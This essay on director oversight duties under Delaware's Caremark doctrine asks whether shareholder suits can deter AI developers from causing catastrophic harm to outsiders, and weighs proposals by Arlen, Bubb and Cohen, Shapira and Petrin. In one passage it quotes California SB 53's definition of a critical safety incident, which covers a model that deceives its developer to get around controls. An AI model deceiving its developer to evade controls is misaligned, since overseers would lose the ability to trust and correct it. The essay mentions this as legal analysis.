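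The company's share of the harm is usually small but varies considerably. The invented developer bore 13 percent, and CrowdStrike's reported costs came to 3.4 percent of a partial estimate of the harm. PG&E bore far more under California's special rule for utilities. Reputational losses don't make up the difference. Arlen, citing research by Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, says companies generally suffer none for offenses such as pollution that don't hurt the people they do business with.

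Shareholders and outsiders therefore want different amounts of caution. According to Zharov, outsiders want the company to obey the laws that protect them whatever the cost, while shareholders want a compliance program in proportion to how close the company itself is to disaster. The two groups' interests align only when that disaster happens.

The critics are right that oversight suits deter too little, but the corporate-loss requirement is only partly to blame. Suppose the invented developer's directors and their insurers could pay $300 million between them, which is more than Boeing, Facebook, Cencora or PG&E recovered. The developer's $65 billion loss is more than 200 times that amount. If a court raised the damages to the full $500 billion of outside harm, the directors and insurers still could not pay more than $300 million. At most, a bigger claim might push the directors to settle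 nearer that limit.

The corporate-loss requirement matters when the company's loss is small. CrowdStrike's reported costs of $181 million are less than $300 million, so a measure based on outside harm could have made its directors pay more, if anyone had proved bad faith. The requirement also matters after a near miss, when the company may have lost almost nothing, and when a judge subtracts the profits of lawbreaking from the loss.

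### Emails, records and reputations

An oversight suit can hurt directors without costing them money. According to Arlen, shareholders who have a credible basis to suspect mismanagement behind some misconduct can obtain internal records, including emails between directors and senior officers, even if they can't show that the board is liable. The contents may embarrass the directors, as happened at Boeing. She adds that shareholders rarely need to prove bad faith at a trial, because directors settle once a complaint survives a motion to dismiss. (Facebook's directors later went to trial, but only for a day.)

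Publicity also reflects harm to outsiders more closely than damages do. If a board ignored a warning that its AI system could shut down hospitals, newspapers will print the emails whether or not the patients have a good claim against the company. The economic loss rule and contractual caps on liability limit what the company pays, but they don't protect its directors' reputations. A suit with little money at stake can therefore still frighten a board, which is a good reply to the critics.

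However, it depends on shareholders being able to get the records. Delaware narrowed their access in 2025, and Texas now lets companies bar derivative suits by anyone who holds less than 3 percent of the shares, as Bubb and Cohen report. If the market valued the invented developer at its $80 billion in net assets, a 3 percent stake would cost $2.4 billion. Arlen argued in 2023 that companies would struggle to get Delaware's legislature to curtail these suits, since large institutional investors would resist any limit on liability for bad faith. The 2025 change instead limited shareholders' access to evidence.

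Records also help only if someone wrote the damaging information down. A board that fears disclosure can ask for fewer reports, as Vice Chancellor Zurn worried in the second Boeing case. And shareholders need some misconduct to investigate, so they might not get access to the records if a lawful release ended in disaster.

### Leaving outsiders to other laws

One response to the critics is to keep the corporate-loss requirement and protect outsiders by other means. Stephen Bainbridge and two co-authors took a strong version of this position in 2008. As Bubb and Cohen describe it, a board could weigh the cost of obeying a regulation against the expected penalties, and judges should respect a well-informed decision. Delaware rejects this view because it treats directors who knowingly break the law for profit as disloyal.

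A more modest objection to making oversight suits answer for harm to outsiders still holds. Shareholders may profit from lawbreaking, which makes them odd guardians of the public, and Elizabeth Pollman has called directors' duties to the company "a poor fit for constraining corporate disobedience". Milton Friedman objected on democratic grounds that managers who give up profits for social goals are in effect imposing taxes and deciding how to spend them, which is a job for elected governments. Injury law can pay victims and regulation can require precautions before anyone gets hurt, but an oversight suit does neither.

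But governments don't enforce their laws very well. Arlen describes the responsible agencies as woefully underfunded and cites a study by Eugene Soltes of companies that committed hundreds of violations a year, none of which came to light. She notes that after the financial crisis, Congress publicly promised more money for corporate enforcement and then quietly declined to provide it. Even a fine of the right size may fail to deter misconduct, because the company pays it while the managers who gain from weak controls keep their bonuses.

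A defender of the present rule could rightly answer that catastrophes are hard to hide. A bribe may stay secret for decades, but everyone would notice if hospitals and payment networks failed for a week. But a developer that skips a safety test before an accident leaves no more trace than a company that pays a bribe, and the best time to catch it is before the release.

Regulators could also raise the fines, but Bubb and Cohen see two problems. First, even a sound compliance system can't prevent every violation, so a fine large enough to eliminate violations could ruin companies that had made every reasonable effort, and might be more than they could pay. Second, very high fines can push companies to spend more on compliance than the harm it prevents would justify. Both problems are reasons to inspect companies' conduct before harm occurs, which a well-funded regulator could do better than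 a shareholder. For AI, the choice between the two depends on whether such a regulator exists. California's SB 53, with its $1 million maximum fine, is a weak substitute for a director's duty to the company, and the two can coexist.

### A duty shaped by public danger

Arlen would keep the damages as they are and change what boards must do. She argues that a duty written only to protect shareholders will fail whenever crime is profitable. A board that never learns of a violation has no obligation to stop it, so directors who want profits have a reason not to ask about violations.

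She would therefore require directors to adopt systems that detect violations and report them to the board, to obtain regular reports about suspected violations and weaknesses in those systems, and to oversee the resulting investigations themselves. These duties would apply when a violation is especially serious for the company or for society. A court could start with laws that guard against death or serious injury, and with fields that the government regulates heavily, particularly if companies must report their own violations.

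Liability would still require bad faith, but bad faith would be easier to recognize, because a judge can check whether a board asked for reports of detected violations much more easily than whether its safety program was good. Once directors know of a violation, they must act. They are more willing than managers to tell the authorities because they are less likely to suffer personally from an investigation. Arlen would deliberately give directors a personal reason to stop crimes that make shareholders money, whereas corporate law normally tries to align directors' interests with shareholders'.

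Arlen believes Delaware has begun to do this. The cancer-drug subsidiary brought in only a small part of AmerisourceBergen's revenue, yet the court treated its compliance as "mission critical". She thinks the danger to patients explains the result better than any danger to the company. But Glasscock, who decided that case, said that whether oversight suits should also encourage good corporate citizenship was a question "for academic discussion, not judicial resolution", as Zharov records. Arlen may be right about what influenced him, but he did not claim the power to do what she recommends.

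Her examples are ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft, so extending her test to AI is an extrapolation, though it seems a fair one. According to the Stanford Law School essay, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A board with no way of hearing about such incidents would look much like Blue Bell's. The change would matter most at a conglomerate where AI was a small division, because directors there could otherwise say the danger wasn't central to the business.

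The obvious weakness, which Arlen accepts, is that the damages would still be the company's loss. She says that once a crime has come to light and cost the company money, some shareholders will try to shift that cost to the directors, even if they had been happy with the crime beforehand. Such suits work less well if the company gained more from the crime than it lost and a judge subtracts its profits from the damages.

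### Two duties instead of one

Bubb and Cohen deal with that weakness by ignoring the profits, and they would also lower the standard of fault. Directors would be liable for gross negligence in overseeing legal compliance, meaning a process so poor that no reasonable board could think it adequate. Suppose a trucking company's software reliably detects drivers who work illegal hours, but the company rewards drivers for meeting delivery targets that require those hours. The pay scheme undermines the monitoring, and the board could be liable even if it never decided to break the law. An AI developer that ran careful safety tests but paid its engineers for early releases could be in a similar position, though Bubb and Cohen don't discuss that case.

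On this view, only deliberate choices would count as bad faith. Two boards might approve the same compliance budget, one because more spending would add little to compliance and the other because breaking the law is cheaper than obeying it. Courts should normally respect the first board's judgment, but the second board is liable however well it deliberated.

Shareholders could not waive the duty in the company's charter, since it would also protect workers, consumers and others who had no say. This is a large change from the present treatment of gross negligence, and Bubb and Cohen have to argue that obeying the law is part of the duty of loyalty to justify it.

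Arlen disagrees with them about negligence. She thinks a court can't tell whether a compliance system strikes the right balance, because that depends on pay, promotions and many other choices particular to each company, and because hindsight makes every failure look foreseeable. Directors who couldn't be sure of avoiding liability might overspend on compliance or resist looking for violations. Bubb and Cohen reply that judges have long reviewed boards' procedures for gross negligence in other settings and would face no greater difficulty here. For AI, Arlen's caution seems wise. A judge can see that nobody told the board about a failed test, but to decide whether the tests were grossly inadequate, the judge would have to choose between experts in a field with few settled standards.

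Bubb and Cohen also answer the objection that shareholders are the wrong people to enforce a duty to the public. Under the False Claims Act, private citizens already receive a share of what they recover from those who defraud the federal government, and private plaintiffs can enforce several environmental statutes. In each case the plaintiff needs only enough of a stake to bring the suit. If damages were calculated without counting the company's profits, a shareholder's lawyer would have a fee worth pursuing.

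Companies might leave Delaware rather than accept such a duty, and eXp's interest in Texas suggests that the risk is real. But Congress can replace state corporate law when a scandal makes it look too lenient. It did so in part after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and a catastrophic AI accident might well have the same effect. *Where is the Care in Caremark?* (Kershaw 2025) argues that Delaware judges already respond to such pressure. Formally, they ask what directors knew and intended, but Kershaw thinks that public expectations of reasonable care, which rose after the financial crisis, shape their decisions, and he wants the courts to acknowledge this.

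None of this would help if the release was lawful. Bubb and Cohen's separate duty to monitor business risks would cover a lawful release, but a charter could waive the damages. After an incident like the SolarWinds attack, where no law specified how the company had to manage the risk, shareholders could prove the directors were at fault and still recover nothing.

### Dangers to reputation

Some writers would extend oversight suits to lawful dangers that threaten the company's reputation. In *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties* (2022), Shapira argues that a risk needn't be a legal one to support an oversight suit. He would require directors to monitor an environmental, social or governance (ESG) issue, such as pollution, workplace harassment or data security, if neglecting it could wreck the company's ability to hire staff, raise money or sell its products. He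 lists AI bias among the subjects that future suits might cover. In 2021, Leo Strine and two co-authors recommended that companies combine their work on legal oversight and ESG in one strategy.

Shapira thinks oversight suits can supplement other kinds of enforcement because they hold individuals responsible and force information upward inside a company, which makes willful ignorance harder to maintain. He does not claim that they should be the main remedy for social harm.

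Shapira's argument has fared badly in court so far. He expected cybersecurity to count as mission critical in most industries. The essay from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics notes that the SolarWinds court agreed it was for companies providing online services, but the court dismissed the suit anyway. Shapira also acknowledges that his approach makes directors liable for inattention only if the issue is critical to the company's own success. He cites research finding that most ESG news hardly moves share prices. Under this version of the duty, an AI developer's directors would not be liable if the company's system harmed people who had never been its customers, in a way that its customers didn't mind.

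### Giving the money to the victims

A court or legislature could also keep directors liable for a failure of oversight but send their payment to a fund for the people the company had injured. Shapira suggests something like this in *Conceptualizing Caremark*, as a way to stop shareholders from collecting a windfall after profitable lawbreaking.

Bubb and Cohen refuse to base damages on social harm partly because the company would receive the money. Paying victims instead would be fairer, and it would also remove that objection. A court could then award something for the shopkeepers whose losses never became a cost to the company. The fund could give priority to people with no claim of their own, so that nobody collected twice for the same injury.

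An oversight suit would pay outsiders very little. Suppose the developer's directors and insurers contributed $300 million and the shareholders' lawyers took a quarter of it. The remaining $225 million would have to cover $280 billion in lost trade, or 80 cents for every $1,000 a shop lost. The suit against PG&E's directors brought the fire victims' trust only about half a percent of what the trust had awarded.

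A fund would also take money from the company, which has itself lost $65 billion. Its shareholders might reasonably object to giving up the company's claim, and so might the bank that lent to the developer if the developer were insolvent. As a compromise, the company could keep compensation for its own loss and send only the excess to the fund. That would address the complaint about windfalls, but victims would usually get nothing, because directors can seldom pay even the company's loss.

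Shareholders would have less reason to sue for outsiders' benefit, but their lawyers bring most of these suits in the hope of a fee, which a court could award from the fund. The False Claims Act works in much the same way, with the government taking most of the money and the private plaintiff getting a share. The fund couldn't do much to compensate outsiders. Its main value would be to justify a suit when the company had lost little or had profited.

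### A duty to the public

None of these proposals changes the board's basic task of protecting the company. Suppose a precaution would cost the hypothetical developer $5 billion and cut the chance of the accident from 10 percent to 6 percent. It would save the company an expected $2.6 billion and outsiders an expected $20 billion. A loyal and fully informed board that thought only of its shareholders' money would turn it down. An oversight suit over that decision could not succeed unless some law required the precaution, however generously the court calculated damages.

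A legislature could change this by giving directors of especially dangerous companies a duty to the public as well. An AI developer's board would then have to take the $20 billion into account. The argument for such a duty is similar to one about large banks, whose collapse can damage a whole economy while their shareholders lose only what they invested. A public benefit corporation's directors must already consider the people it affects, but those people can't sue. A public authority could enforce the new duty on the public's behalf.

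Bubb and Cohen repeat a familiar warning that directors who must serve several groups at once can justify almost anything as serving one of them. A board could release a dangerous medical AI on the ground that it would save more patients than it harmed. A duty to outsiders would have to be narrower, perhaps an obligation not to expose the public to a large risk of mass harm without the precautions a reasonable regulator would demand.

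Someone would then have to decide what those precautions are. Arlen's doubts about judges apply even more here, because a Delaware judge would have to weigh the value of an AI system against the chance that it causes a catastrophe. A specialized agency would be better at this, but if it knows which precautions are reasonable, it could require them directly. The duty would then mainly add a personal penalty for directors who ignored the agency's rules or concealed a danger from it.

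That could still be worth having, particularly if the agency could impose a penalty other than damages, such as barring a director from serving on any board. Insurance can't undo a ban, and the agency could impose one without calculating anyone's loss. It could also act after a near miss or before any incident.

Arlen argues that if directors were personally and strictly liable for every violation that came to light, they would spend too much of the company's money protecting themselves and would discourage the company from looking for violations. The second effect could be dangerous with AI, because developers learn what their systems can do largely by testing them, and directors who feared the results might prefer to run fewer tests. Any penalty should therefore fall on directors who fail to test or who hide the results, not on those who find a danger and report it.

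### Suing directors, or only the company

Victims could avoid the corporate-loss requirement by suing the directors directly. Petrin, writing about AI, notes that harm to outsiders can lead to both direct and derivative claims against directors and officers. A direct claim is attractive because the damages depend on the victim's injury, the victim keeps the money, and the victim doesn't have to ask the board for permission to sue.

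But directors are not liable to a stranger merely because they sit on the board. The victim has to show that a director personally committed a wrong, which is much easier if the director ordered the release of a system he knew to be faulty than if he never asked about it. In a typical oversight failure, the director never asked. The shopkeepers would also face the economic loss rule again, since it applies whether a stranger sues a director or a company for carelessness.

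Legislators could relax these rules for directors who consciously disregarded a grave danger. Bubb and Cohen give reasons to doubt that this would achieve much, though they are discussing penalties on individual wrongdoers generally. Outsiders find it hard to discover who inside a company was at fault, and sometimes no single person was. The penalty needed to deter someone soon exceeds what that person owns. The company also usually keeps the gains from the misconduct, so it still has an incentive to tolerate more. In addition, thousands of victims would compete with the company, and with each other, for payment from the same insurance policy.

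Petrin expects the law to move the other way in the long run. AI systems may make it harder to trace an accident to any one person's mistake, and may take over some of managers' decisions. Courts would then ask whether the business as a whole had met a proper standard, and managers' personal fault would play only a marginal role. He offers this more as a prediction than as a proposal. The change would help victims in one respect, by letting them recover from the company without identifying the engineer or executive at fault.

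However, moving liability entirely to the company would bring back the problem Arlen begins with. Managers and directors who gain personally from weak controls may not care enough about a fine that the shareholders pay. If the company can't cover the harm, even the shareholders have little reason to care about the part they will never pay.

Courts still expect directors to take personal responsibility. In 2026 the Federal Court of Australia said that directors may use AI to help them read board papers, but it warned against letting AI summaries replace careful reading and said that technology "cannot displace judgment". Petrin thinks this may be the first judgment to comment directly on directors' own use of AI. Under that approach, a director who relied on a summary that left out a safety warning could still be careless. Under Delaware's duty of oversight he would probably escape liability,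 because he would not have known about the warning. The company would then owe its victims more and have nobody to recover the money from.
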